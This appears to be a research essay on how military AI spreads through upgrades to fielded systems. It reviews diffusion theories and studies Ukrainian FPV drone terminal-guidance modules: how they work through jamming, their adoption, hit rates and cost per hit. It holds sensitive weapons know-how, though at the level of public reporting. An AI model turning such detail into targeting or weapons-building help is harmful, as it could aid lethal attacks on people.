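# How AI capability spreads through upgrades to weapons and systems already in service

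## What an upgrade is and what theories of military diffusion predict

Armed forces can acquire artificial intelligence by buying new machines designed around it and raising new units to run them, or by adding it to the drones, aircraft and command networks they already own. An upgrade is a new capability for a system or design already in service. It may come as software alone, as a small module that a technician fits, or in newly built systems of the same design. The installed base is all the systems in service that could receive the upgrade. Diffusion is the spread of a capability, both within one armed force (from a trial unit to the rest of the fleet) and from that force to others.

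Governments have long experience of monitoring and restricting new weapons. They can count aircraft carriers and license missile exports, but upgrades are harder to observe. The evidence is mixed on whether upgrades also spread faster than new hardware and whether they are harder to stop.

The US military's Maven Smart System, targeting software from Palantir, is an example of such an upgrade. For years it relied mainly on machine vision, software that detects, tracks or classifies objects in camera images. According to an official cited in Steckler (2026), *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, machine vision took the targeting process from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, took it to 5,000. Neither step required a new aircraft or missile. Yet Steckler judges that faster targeting in the war with Iran brought the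 United States no strategic success and did not change how it fights. Theories of diffusion should be able to explain why a fiftyfold increase in targeting speed did not have these broader effects.

### Three kinds of upgrade

The simplest upgrade is a software update to units already in service. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone that a pilot flies remotely. An autonomous Reaper would look the same as the current one and differ only in its code.

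Copying code costs almost nothing, so an update can in principle reach every system in service at once. Each system must have enough spare computing power to run the new program, and someone must have the access to load it. The program can also come from outside the arms industry. For example, anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, and a force that has downloaded one keeps its copy whatever the developer later decides.

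Small drones often need extra hardware before they can run new software. The typical attack drone of the war in Ukraine is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a cheap machine that a pilot flies through a live video feed and usually expends in the attack. Its weak point is the radio link. Jamming, or radio interference, can cut a drone's link to its pilot or to satellite navigation. One remedy is terminal guidance, which steers the drone automatically over the last stretch of flight, once the pilot has selected a target. This requires the drone to carry a processor that can run AI software without a network link. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that fit on such small processors perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions, and every extra sensor adds weight and draws power. Somebody also has to manufacture this hardware, pay for it and move it across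 borders.

A factory can also build the new capability into its next batch of an existing design. This is a slow way to upgrade fighter aircraft, which serve for decades, because the older aircraft stay in service and the fleet becomes mixed. But a lasting upgrade to drones that fly only once has to be made in production. The Australian Army Research Centre counts seven Ukrainian companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and more than 500 making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, or over 12,000 a day. If units use up drones about as fast as they arrive, a change on the production line spreads through the whole fleet without a recall.

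So for expendable weapons, the drones in the warehouse are the least durable part of the installed base. The design, the factories that build it, the pilots and their ground equipment all last longer. This is also true of loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until an operator or a program finds a target, then dive onto it.

This makes the effect of upgrades hard to measure. A new production run counts as an upgrade because the crews and tactics carry over, but it is also a purchase of new hardware. Attributing every improved drone to the upgrade therefore overstates its effect by including the contribution of manufacturing new drones. A fairer method compares the time taken to add a capability to an existing design with the time taken to field a new design for the same job.

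### Adoption-capacity theory

The most useful starting point is *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) by Horowitz, a political scientist who later ran emerging-capabilities policy at the Pentagon. His adoption-capacity theory holds that an innovation's spread depends on how much money and organisational change it requires, and on how well each state can supply them. The theory applies once states have had enough exposure to the innovation, according to passages quoted in Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book. Horowitz considers ignorance of the innovation a separate and less important obstacle.

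He calls the demand for money financial intensity. It depends on how much each unit of the hardware costs and on whether the underlying capability draws on commercial technology or on technology that only armed forces use. Commercial demand helps a capability spread faster. In the nineteenth century, companies laid railway track almost everywhere to move freight, and armies used the railways too, so no country kept a railway advantage for long. Stealth aircraft are at the other extreme because each one is very expensive and there is no demand for them outside the military.

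Organisational capital is a force's ability to change its units, training and doctrine to use an innovation. Horowitz judges how much an innovation requires by whether adopting it disrupts the force's critical task (what the organisation believes it exists to do) or the status of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force. He judges how much a force has by its age, its spending on research and development and how broadly it defines its task. Young forces that experiment and define their task broadly should find change easier. Steckler illustrates a shortage of organisational capital with the US Army, which began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025.

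Putting the two variables together gives four combinations.

| Money needed | Organisational change needed | Expected pattern | Main case in the 2010 book |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Most states drop out, align with a leader or look for a counter | Aircraft carrier warfare |
| High | Low | Rich states adopt and pull away from the rest, until costs fall | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Flexible newcomers adopt, established organisations hold back | Suicide terrorism |
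| Low | Low | Fast, wide spread and a short lead for the first adopter | None |

Adopting a weapon takes more than owning the hardware, as the aircraft carrier shows. Britain's navy invented the carrier in 1918, but it was the world's best battleship navy and saw carriers mainly as a source of spotter planes for its guns. The American and Japanese navies, with less invested in battleships, realized that a carrier was a mobile airfield. Navies that later accepted the idea still struggled to operate ship, aircraft and escorts together; the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Most navies settled for submarines and anti-ship missiles that threaten carriers.

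Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require relatively little organisational change. Even a crude bomb works, and a state can pay for its programme gradually, whereas a half-built carrier is useless. Nuclear weapons therefore widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. As knowledge spread and more scientists gained experience, the weapons became cheaper to develop and more states acquired them. Erickson (2011), in *Michael C. Horowitz, The Diffusion of Military Power*, summarises the political consequence: costly innovations favour the wealthy and powerful, while organisationally demanding ones can tip the balance towards smaller, nimbler actors.

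An upgrade seems to belong in the bottom row, because it is cheap compared with a new platform and the same people do the same job with better tools. The book's main cases do not test that row, so the theory's most relevant prediction is an extrapolation.

Horowitz also examines HMS Dreadnought and the big-gun battleships that followed it, which were so far ahead of older ships that Britain's huge existing fleet lost much of its value. Germany, which had less of an old fleet to replace, gained ground. Upgrades should instead favour whoever already owns the most equipment, because they keep old equipment useful.

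Horowitz tested the organisational half of the theory on terrorist groups. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* examines groups that adopted suicide attacks and groups that did not, and finds that the demands of organisational change and links between groups shaped which ones adopted them. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, re-examined the case in *The spread of military innovations*. They conclude that it fails to support the theory once they correct problems in the research design, and that the tactical incentive to overcome a technologically superior enemy must also be considered. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, they object in particular to using an organisation's age to measure its flexibility and propose using its size instead.

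The dispute over measurement matters less for upgrades than the point about incentives. Two armies that jam each other's drones every day have a very strong reason to adopt terminal guidance, whether it comes as a module or as a new weapon. Fast spread in wartime is therefore weaker evidence for adoption-capacity theory than it seems.

### Two futures for military AI

Horowitz's theory concerns major innovations that have already taken shape. In 2018 he thought AI had not yet reached that stage. He compared it to electricity or the combustion engine, an enabling technology with many uses, and said the theory needed adapting before it would apply to AI. He then used the theory to outline two opposite futures.

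If military algorithms stay similar to civilian ones, AI capability spreads quickly and leads don't last. Tagging vehicles in drone footage, for example, is the same basic task as tagging holiday photographs. Companies have a profit motive to copy one another, and some publish their tools, as Google did with TensorFlow in 2015. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes far less. As capability spreads, the gap narrows between the United States and China, and between other states. Rivals with about equally good machines then compete on numbers and on who first works out how to organise around the machines.

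If the most important military uses of AI have no civilian equivalent, early adopters will keep a large advantage and the upheaval will be confined to the great powers. Horowitz's example of such a use is battle management software that coordinates an entire operation at machine speed. Even image recognition has to withstand jamming, hacking and deliberate deception in the field, unlike in most civilian uses. States with good commercial AI companies may still be unable to fit algorithms into complex weapons with classified components.

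He did not choose between them, but he remarked that the best use of AI in the near to middle term may be to improve existing platforms. He expected Maven to meet little resistance because a program that analyzes drone footage threatens no high-status job. He contrasted it with the X-47B, a prototype drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself. The US Navy funded a tanker drone to refuel piloted jets instead of an armed successor to the X-47B.

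Horowitz has since moved closer to the view that military AI will spread quickly. In *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview he gave after his time at the Pentagon, he describes an era of "precise mass". Essentially any country can now get accurate weapons in large numbers because of AI and autonomy, commercial manufacturing, and precision guidance technology that is about fifty years old.

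### Complexity and complementary assets

The Gillis think that scholars have badly underestimated how hard weapons are to make and use. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) describes two hurdles. The first, the platform challenge, is designing and building the weapon, which takes laboratories, test facilities and experience that a state cannot easily borrow from other industries. The second, the adoption challenge, is putting the weapon to use. *Diffusion Requirements of Military AI* (Bayer 2023), a Munich bachelor's thesis that summarises the argument clearly, stresses that the difficulty depends on where a state starts. A force that already has the right organisation and infrastructure may need only to adapt them, while one that has neither must build both from scratch. Bayer prefers this account to Horowitz's because, on Bayer's reading, financial intensity rests on the assumption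 that money turns into innovation.

Most of what the adoption challenge demands is complementary assets, meaning the bases, networks, skilled people and industry that a weapon needs to be useful. In *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown*, a 2016 essay for The Diplomat, the Gillis argued that the number of countries owning drones, then more than 80, meant little. They compared drones to Caterpillar trucks, which many countries own without being able to wage mechanised war, and to trains, which are of little use in a country with hardly any track. Most states lacked the communications satellites to fly a drone much beyond 100 kilometres. The Gillis also found that even well-resourced states had struggled to produce or adopt the loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft they wanted. These included Britain, Germany, the United States and France, which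 spent almost fifteen years on failed attempts to match American and Israeli surveillance drones before deciding in 2013 to buy the Reaper.

Their later article, *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), examines whether countries can catch up by copying. Latecomers once benefited from the leaders' research, and many scholars assume that globalisation and cyber-espionage make this even easier now. The Gillis reply that weapons have become so complex that the added difficulty of copying them offsets the easier access. They compare Germany's naval race with Britain before 1915 with China's attempt to imitate American stealth fighters. They regard the Chinese case as favourable to the opposite view because China had access to so much foreign technology. Gady's interview, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), explains why copying is hard. Much of the knowledge behind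 a weapon is tacit, spread across thousands of people who have never written it down, and a stolen blueprint may not show how the parts fit together. Mauro Gilli said that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

Gilli and Gilli (2018) say in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* that this argument applies to software too, even though code is written down. They consider 5.9 defects per thousand lines a relatively small error rate, but a modern fighter runs on millions of lines, and at that rate each million contains 5,900 defects that somebody has to find. They add that a military network performs only as well as its weakest node, so an excellent new drone adds little to a force whose data links and maintenance lag behind.

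In 2016 the Gillis forecast that only the wealthiest and most advanced countries would field drones effective enough to affect the global distribution of power. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away." Ukraine's drone production makes both statements look premature. The US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* attributes today's cheap precision strikes to a plunge in the cost and weight of computing, a change that an argument from rising complexity would miss. The Gillis were, however, writing about power between states, and they expected simple countermeasures to blunt drones, as jamming has. They and three co-authors remained sceptical in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022).

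The Gillis' reasoning implies that upgrades are easier to adopt for forces that already own the platform, but hard to spread to others. A force that owns the platform already has the complementary assets an upgrade needs, such as the airfield, the data links and the trained crew, so it has met much of the adoption challenge in advance. A force without the platform gains nothing from a copy of the software. A force with a different platform has to solve the integration problem again, with people who lack the first team's tacit knowledge.

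### Electricity as a precedent

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) plausibly class AI as a general-purpose technology rather than as one weapon among others. Many sectors use such a technology, but its full benefits come only after people reorganise work around it. Economists identify general-purpose technologies by three features: great scope for continual improvement, a wide variety of uses across many users, and dependence on changes in the technologies around them. Screws don't qualify because they do only one thing, even though every industry uses them. Aircraft engines don't qualify either, but computers do.

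The argument rests mainly on the need for surrounding changes, which the electrification of factories illustrates. Steam-powered factories ran their machines from one central engine through shafts and belts. Owners who merely replaced the steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which meant changing the factory's layout. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but their full effect on manufacturing productivity didn't come until the 1920s.

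Ding and Dafoe expect the military effects of a general-purpose technology to come late and to spread across many separate uses, most of them mundane. Some effects will be indirect, because a more productive economy makes better weapons. They also expect the advantage to go to forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology, a claim they call the industrial dependency hypothesis. Russia, for example, pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904, but its output of electricity per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and it could not exploit electrification as Britain did. Ding and Dafoe compare this case with the submarine, which arrived in the same decades but was not a general-purpose technology, to check that Russia's difficulty was specific to electricity rather than a result of Russian organisation generally.

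Ding and Dafoe's history includes upgrades in the strict sense. In 1898 all the forts in New York harbour received dynamos for searchlights. By 1914 about half of Britain's battle fleet had director firing, in which one central officer aims and fires the guns together by electrical signal. A naval historian they cite classes several such uses of electricity as minor improvements. Ding and Dafoe agree that each was small, but argue that the military transformation came from their accumulation.

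They disagree with Horowitz, who had written that commercially driven AI could narrow gaps between armed forces. They reply that laggards do not inevitably catch up, and that the slow work of absorbing the technology favours the industrially strong, though they concede that a narrowing gap was only one of two futures he described. The disagreement is partly about what counts as successful diffusion. They say an army that acquires a single dynamo should not count, and by that standard a software update that reaches every aircraft in a fleet may not count either. But the two sides also disagree about the factual question of whether forces that receive an upgrade late end up closer to the leaders in what they can do.

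Ding has since applied the distinction to China. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he argues that China is far worse at spreading technology through its economy than at inventing it. Patents and research spending overstate its technological strength, because its businesses have been slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and robots. If the industrial dependency hypothesis is right, the same weakness should appear in China's armed forces. The case for the hypothesis still depends largely on electricity, a single technology that Ding and Dafoe chose because it is typical of its class, and the comparison with AI is an assumption that military evidence has not yet confirmed.

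### Four predictions

Upgrades should spread faster than new hardware built for the same purpose. Adoption-capacity theory supports this prediction most directly, because an upgrade requires less money and less organizational change, the two factors that Horowitz says govern diffusion. He also states that capabilities based in hardware often spread more slowly than those based in software. Gilli and Gilli would expect the difficulty of integration to cancel much of this advantage. An upgrade that took as long as a comparable new weapon would count against the prediction, as would a new weapon that spread as quickly as an upgrade once a war made it urgent. A quick demonstration on one aircraft is not evidence either way, because prototypes of new weapons can also be built quickly.

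The capability should also spread only within the installed base. The Gillis provide the main support for this prediction, since an upgrade is worthless without the platform and its complementary assets. The relevant base may be much smaller than the fleet, because old processors or closed software can rule out most units of the right model. The prediction would fail if forces that did not own the system acquired the capability anyway, which is easy to imagine with cheap commercial drones. The limit matters little where a newcomer can buy an installed base in a few months, so the prediction should hold best for fighter aircraft and worst for quadcopters.

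Ding and Dafoe expect upgrades to improve existing tasks without changing how a force fights. Horowitz agrees about the short run, and thinks this is why such upgrades are adopted so easily, since nobody important has to give anything up. Only an upgrade that soon led a force to create new kinds of unit, rewrite its doctrine or drop an old way of operating would be clear evidence against Ding and Dafoe. A few years without such changes would fit their theory, which allows decades for the full effect, but would also fit a future in which AI never changes warfare much.

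Finally, upgrades should leave fewer control points, meaning places in the supply or use of a capability where a state or supplier could stop, slow or withdraw it. None of these scholars makes this exact claim, but it follows from Horowitz's points that commercial software is hard to keep from others, that a finished algorithm no longer needs the computers that trained it, and that rivals cannot watch an AI programme grow as they can watch a carrier being built. The rival theories suggest where he might be wrong. If integration depends on the original manufacturer's tacit knowledge, as the Gillis would expect, the manufacturer can refuse to help. If armed forces must rely on civilian industry, as Ding and Dafoe argue, a civilian company can cut them off. A single case in which a supplier withheld an update, or a government cut off the chips for a module, and the capability stalled as a result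 would be better evidence than a long list of places where someone might have intervened.

This last prediction should depend a good deal on the kind of upgrade. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer has no reliable way to control it. A module still requires processors and cameras, and a new production run requires a supply of every component in the drone. A general claim that upgrades escape control would ignore these differences.

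### Five measures

Time to first use is the obvious measure of speed. It should run from when the underlying capability became available to the force to its first use in operations. Counting a test flight or press release as first use makes adoption look faster than it was, because these come earlier. Official targets can also mislead. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release but leaves the method to later guidance. Thirty days would be very fast, but the department could meet that target with only a handful of early-adopter offices using the model.

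A second measure is therefore needed, the share of the fleet that has the upgrade. For aircraft, this is the number of upgraded units as a fraction of all units of the type. For expendable drones, the stock is close to meaningless, and the better figure is the share of current production that carries the capability, or the share of sorties that use it. Companies often announce cumulative deliveries, but these can't be converted into a share without knowing how many drones the force consumed over the same period.

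A study of which other forces adopted an upgrade needs to distinguish how they got it. A state that bought the upgrade from the same supplier shows that the supplier was willing to sell. One that copied it shows that the obstacles to imitation were low, a claim that Gilli and Gilli dispute. When an enemy independently develops the same upgrade because it faces the same jamming, nothing has passed between the two forces, although a map of adopters would look the same.

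The best evidence of how much reorganisation an upgrade required is the changes a force would not otherwise have made, such as new units, new job specialties, altered training or changes in who may authorise an attack. A short course for existing operators is a small change, while a separate branch of the service is a large one that would make the upgrade cost more than its purchase price.

The last measure is where somebody could have stopped the spread. The record has to name the actor, what that actor controlled and when that control ended. For example, a chip maker has control until the shipment leaves, and a software supplier has it until the customer holds the source code. The record should also include how long the recipient would have needed to find a substitute, because a supply chain diagram doesn't show whether a control point would cause a delay of two weeks or five years.

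## Target-homing modules for Ukraine's small attack drones

Ukrainian forces have been buying target-homing modules for their FPV drones since 2024, and the modules appear to work. By late 2026, though, they had probably spread less widely than reels of optical cable, which also counter jamming but contain no AI. Yet if cheap upgrades spread quickly anywhere, they should do so among these drones. A homing module adds little to the price, factories make thousands of new drones a day, the pilots are already in their units, and Russian jamming gives them all an urgent reason to want one.

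### How a module finishes an attack

The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone steers it until impact, but the radio link often fails just before then. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains why, drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach roughly 200 to 300 metres, and hills and buildings also block the signal. Even on a clear channel, the picture can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving truck harder to hit.

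A terminal guidance module removes the need for the radio link over that last stretch. The pilot flies the drone to the area manually, finds a target in the video and marks it. Software on the drone then follows the marked object from one camera image to the next and steers towards it. If the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's radius, the drone can continue through the jamming because it no longer needs a radio signal. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law showed CSIS how its TFL-1 module works. One algorithm tracks the target, another controls the flight, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

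Locking onto a target is an old principle, which the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares to the focus tracking on a decent camera. Recent software is better at holding the lock. Simpler software follows a patch of pixels and can lose a vehicle when it drives into shadow or under trees. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, says his company's software keeps the lock because it recognises the object itself.

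According to the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the TFL-1 module takes over only for the final 500 metres, although it also has a cruise mode that keeps a jammed drone on course until the signal returns. Operators expect to hit a tank, but can't count on hitting the thin part of its armour.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence states in *Smart weapons* that a human operator makes the final decision on which target to attack. That is a fair description of these modules, but the operator now makes the decision earlier. While the link survives, the pilot of at least one widely used system can still make small corrections to the drone's course. Once jamming has cut the link, nobody can correct the attack or call it off, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. The Fourth Law's own drone has a top speed of 80 km/h, at which it takes about 23 seconds to fly 500 metres. A rival module, ZIR,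 can operate by itself for up to 3 kilometres, which takes more than two minutes at the same speed.

Those seconds matter because the software cannot reassess the pilot's choice of target. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a tank from a person, but that nobody has worked out how to make it distinguish a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. The pilot makes the only judgement of that kind in the attack, when locking on to the target.

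### How far the modules have spread

CSIS reports that Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds that year, so the order equaled about 0.5 percent of output.

The orders then grew. In 2025 the software company Auterion agreed to deliver 33,000 of its Skynode modules by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. Its chief executive said this was ten times the size of the previous contract (Militarnyi, *Ukraine to Receive 33,000 AI-Based Guidance Modules for Drones*). In July 2026 Auterion and the Ukrainian manufacturer Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike FPV drones fitted with a version of the module called Skynode S. Germany is paying for the drones, and the companies install the modules there (Rozouvan 2026, *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*).

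Drone production also grew, so a larger order did not equip a larger share of drones. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's annual output of FPV drones at 4.5 million by 2025, and Auterion's 33,000 modules would equip 0.7 percent of them. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Ukraine allocated about 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026, and 50,000 Shrikes would be under 0.6 percent of that number. These are single orders from one supplier, so they give a minimum for the total share but don't show how much higher it could be.

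Ukraine's Ministry of Defence wants 100 percent of frontline drones to have AI capabilities but doesn't give the current percentage. It counts more than 70 AI and computer vision systems in use against enemy targets and more than 200 Ukrainian companies making AI-enabled drones. The count of systems doesn't show how widely each is used, since one that three crews are trying out counts the same as one that a whole brigade relies on. In the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from September 2026, officials say that successful strikes with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of the year. Without a starting number, that could mean a rise from 100 to 1,000 or from 5,000 to 50,000.

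In September 2025, The Fourth Law and Vyriy, a large Ukrainian drone maker, began mass production of the Vyriy-10 with a TFL-1 as standard. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* that Azhnyuk expected most drones at the front to have similar systems within six to nine months, or between March and June 2026.

He was very probably too optimistic. In September 2026 the ministry still said that autonomous guidance "needs to be scaled up". The same month, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard were flying on optical cable. Jamming can't disrupt a cable link, so those drones need a module much less. Unless many carry one anyway, fewer than a third of the Guard's drones can have had terminal guidance. A developer who builds drones for the Guard under the name Walrus told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots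 don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that both sides had the capability but it was "not widely employed". He may have meant fuller autonomy than homing alone.

Some evidence supports Azhnyuk. The Kyiv Independent describes AI as "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly as last-mile targeting, and Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that more than 30 military formations use the TFL-1 operationally. But a formation with only a few equipped drones would count toward that total.

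The technology moved quickly in interceptors, the drones that chase the Shahed-type attack drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that most Ukrainian interceptors lacked the AI part. The Ukrainian company F-Drones has supplied the military with an interceptor called the LITAVR since autumn 2025. Every LITAVR that has left the factory since March 2026 has terminal guidance, and the company is separately upgrading older ones it had already sold, according to Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works* (2026). F-Drones made the change within about half a year of the first deliveries, although guidance against a fast target moving in three dimensions is, by Azhnyuk's account, much harder than guidance against a truck.

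The Fourth Law spent nearly two years developing the original module, the TFL-1, so a company that adds a mature module to its drones in a few months relies on a lot of earlier work.

### What the success rates measure

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold gain, but the ranges imply a gain of between 3.5 and 8 times, or five times at their midpoints.

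The success rate without the modules is also uncertain. Operators told CSIS that FPV missions typically succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Going from 40 to 75 percent would not quite double a skilled pilot's rate, so the gain depends heavily on who is flying and should be largest for beginners.

Manufacturers give similar figures. Azhnyuk claims that the TFL-1 makes strikes two to four times as effective, and he told the Kyiv Independent that, in preliminary results from one brigade, the hit rate rose from 20 to 80 percent. CSIS also interviewed Azhnyuk, so his figures are not fully independent confirmation. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

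A bigger problem is that none of these sources defines an attempt. A module can do little for a drone that crashes after take-off or never finds a target. If 85 percent of drones locked on to a target, 88 percent of those would have to hit it for 75 percent of launches to succeed. That seems high for cheap drones over a heavily jammed front. If units instead count only drones that locked on, 75 percent is believable, but it isn't comparable with a 15 percent figure that apparently covers whole missions. Brigades that received modules early may also have had better pilots or newer drones, which would further inflate the modules' apparent benefit.

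The Ministry of Defence's test, announced in September 2026, is the best public evidence so far. It was the first large-scale test with a single scenario and clear criteria. Seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts to fly a drone 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits counted as a pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

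The pass rule allows a rough estimate of the systems' hit rate. If attempts are independent, a system that hits 75 percent of the time has an 84 percent chance of passing, so about six of seven such systems would be expected to pass, as happened here. If every system hit only half the time, six or more would pass in about one in sixteen such tests. The hit rate on the range was therefore probably well above half, which is consistent with the CSIS figures if those are measured from lock-on.

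The size of the improvement is unknown because the ministry does not report a trial of pilots flying the same course by hand. It also does not mention any jamming during the test. The drones were fairly large, in Ukraine's class for propellers over 10 inches, and the buyer and the state body that promotes the technology organised the test.

Some of the scepticism about AI drones concerns their ability to find targets. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that when units tried AI-assisted drones at the front, the software often overlooked vehicles that a good pilot would spot. That is a good reason to leave the search to the pilot, as the TFL-1 does, but it has little bearing on whether a drone can hit a target the pilot has marked.

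### What a hit costs

The Vyriy-10 with a TFL-1 sells for $448. The table assumes that an ordinary drone costs $400 and hits 15 percent of the time. It compares that drone with the same drone after an upgrade, first at the midpoint of the CSIS range and then with only the twofold gain at the low end of the manufacturer's claim.

| Drone | Price | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Drone cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
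| Ordinary | $400 | 15% | 6.7 | $2,667 |
| With module, CSIS midpoint | $448 | 75% | 1.3 | $597 |
| With module, twofold gain | $448 | 30% | 3.3 | $1,493 |

The module cuts the drone cost per hit by 78 percent in the optimistic case and 44 percent in the cautious one. The upgraded drone costs only 12 percent more, so the module would pay for itself even if it raised the hit rate only from 15 to 16.8 percent. An army can therefore decide to buy modules without resolving the dispute over success rates, but the dispute matters to a commander who needs to know whether ten drones will stop seven vehicles or only one or two.

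These sums leave out the explosive charge, the crew's time and the danger to the crew on each flight. Including them would favour the module, because each hit would take fewer flights. A skilled crew gains less. At a 50 percent hit rate an ordinary drone costs $800 per hit, and a module that raised the rate to 70 percent would cut this to $640.

Published prices for the module alone range from $50 to $300, mostly because they refer to two different products. CSIS gives $50 to $100 for The Fourth Law's FPV module, and the Kyiv Independent gives roughly $70. The $300 price is for the company's anti-Shahed module, which highlights enemy drones in a thermal image for the pilot of an interceptor. That module costs about $800 with its thermal camera.

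Azhnyuk says that the TFL-1 adds 10 percent to the cost of a drone. On a final price of $448, that would be about $41, which is less than the price of the module. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives the manufacturer's figure as 10 to 20 percent, and 20 percent would be about $75, close to the module's price. The module includes a camera, so the drone maker may save the cost of a separate one. Companies may also absorb part of the expense, as F-Drones did with the LITAVR when it accepted a lower profit to add guidance without raising the price.

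### Data, money and people behind the modules

The modules' share of the fleet has grown slowly despite their good value, partly because they take time to integrate. ZIR's makers designed it to fit almost any strike drone, but each new drone model requires manual adjustment, which takes several weeks to a month. Some drones also need a digital camera in place of an analogue one. A month is very quick for a weapons programme, but Ukraine approved 140 new drone designs and configurations in the first nine months of 2024. The TFL-1 works on quadcopters but doesn't yet fit fixed-wing drones.

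The Ukrainian government has tried to make modules easier to buy. It classifies them as separate components, so the forces can buy them separately from any particular drone. Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, runs an online market where units can choose among 46 AI products. Units also earn points that they can exchange for drones and other equipment, and soldiers have an incentive to fly the upgraded Vyriy-10 because they receive extra points for doing so. Each point is worth about $242 of gear, so one extra point would cover more than half the price of the drone.

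Assembling the training data took longer than any of this. CSIS reports that volunteers who later became the Defence Ministry's Avengers team began in 2022 with footage from fixed cameras along main roads. When Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine, their vehicles stopped driving freely past the cameras, and models trained on that footage lost much of their value. The team switched to drone video, which showed the same vehicles from different angles and at different sizes. It had to agree on standards for labelling images, and volunteers and companies did much of the labelling. The team also found that several small models, each for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one.

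Ukraine has a dataset of 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield. Most of them come from DELTA, the network Ukrainian forces use to share reports and video, and approved companies can train their models on this dataset. More than 100 companies also use a second collection, the Brave1 Dataroom, which focuses on aerial targets. A country at peace would struggle to gather similar data. The shared data helped but wasn't essential, since ZIR's developers trained their target recognition on open-source data.

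Contact with the front also mattered. The American manufacturer Skydio had designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to US requirements from the early 2010s, for places with little jamming, such as Iraq and Afghanistan. Russian jamming defeated it in Ukraine. Skydio's staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing its successor, the X10D. The Fourth Law, which was closer to its users, supplied combat brigades with TFL-1 modules for several months before mass production began. It can also install new software in minutes on drones that have not yet been launched.

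Foreign governments paid for the two large Auterion orders, so adoption may look easier than it would be for a country without such backers.

The modules require only a small change from soldiers. CSIS reports that training on drones with autonomous functions can take between 30 minutes and a day, whereas flying by hand takes many hours of practice. This probably overstates the reduction in training time for the FPV modules, since a pilot must still fly the drone to the target area before the software takes over. But a new pilot can largely skip the hardest part of the course, which is learning to hit a moving vehicle while watching delayed video.

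The crews stay in the same units and do the same job, so in Horowitz's terms the module requires little organisational capital. Ukraine had already built a separate branch for drones, a common data network and hundreds of drone companies, all for reasons other than terminal guidance. Another army could buy the same module for $70 and still lack most of what made it useful in Ukraine, much as Gilli and Gilli would predict.

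### The optical cable as a competitor

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable as it flies. The cable carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam, and the pilot can steer all the way to the target. UNITED24 Media's *Can fiber optic drones be stopped* lists several drawbacks: the drone can fly no farther than its cable reaches, the heavy reel leaves less weight for the warhead, the drone is sensitive to bad weather, and the cable can be damaged in flight. These drones are also slower and harder to fly.

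Fiber-optic drones still spread faster than AI-enhanced ones. *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026) dates their first use at scale to August 2024, during Ukraine's incursion into Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones the same year, so the two technologies started at about the same time. A year later, Euromaidan Press judged in *Russia found Ukraine's drone weakness* (2025) that fiber-optic cable had taken a more central role than AI.

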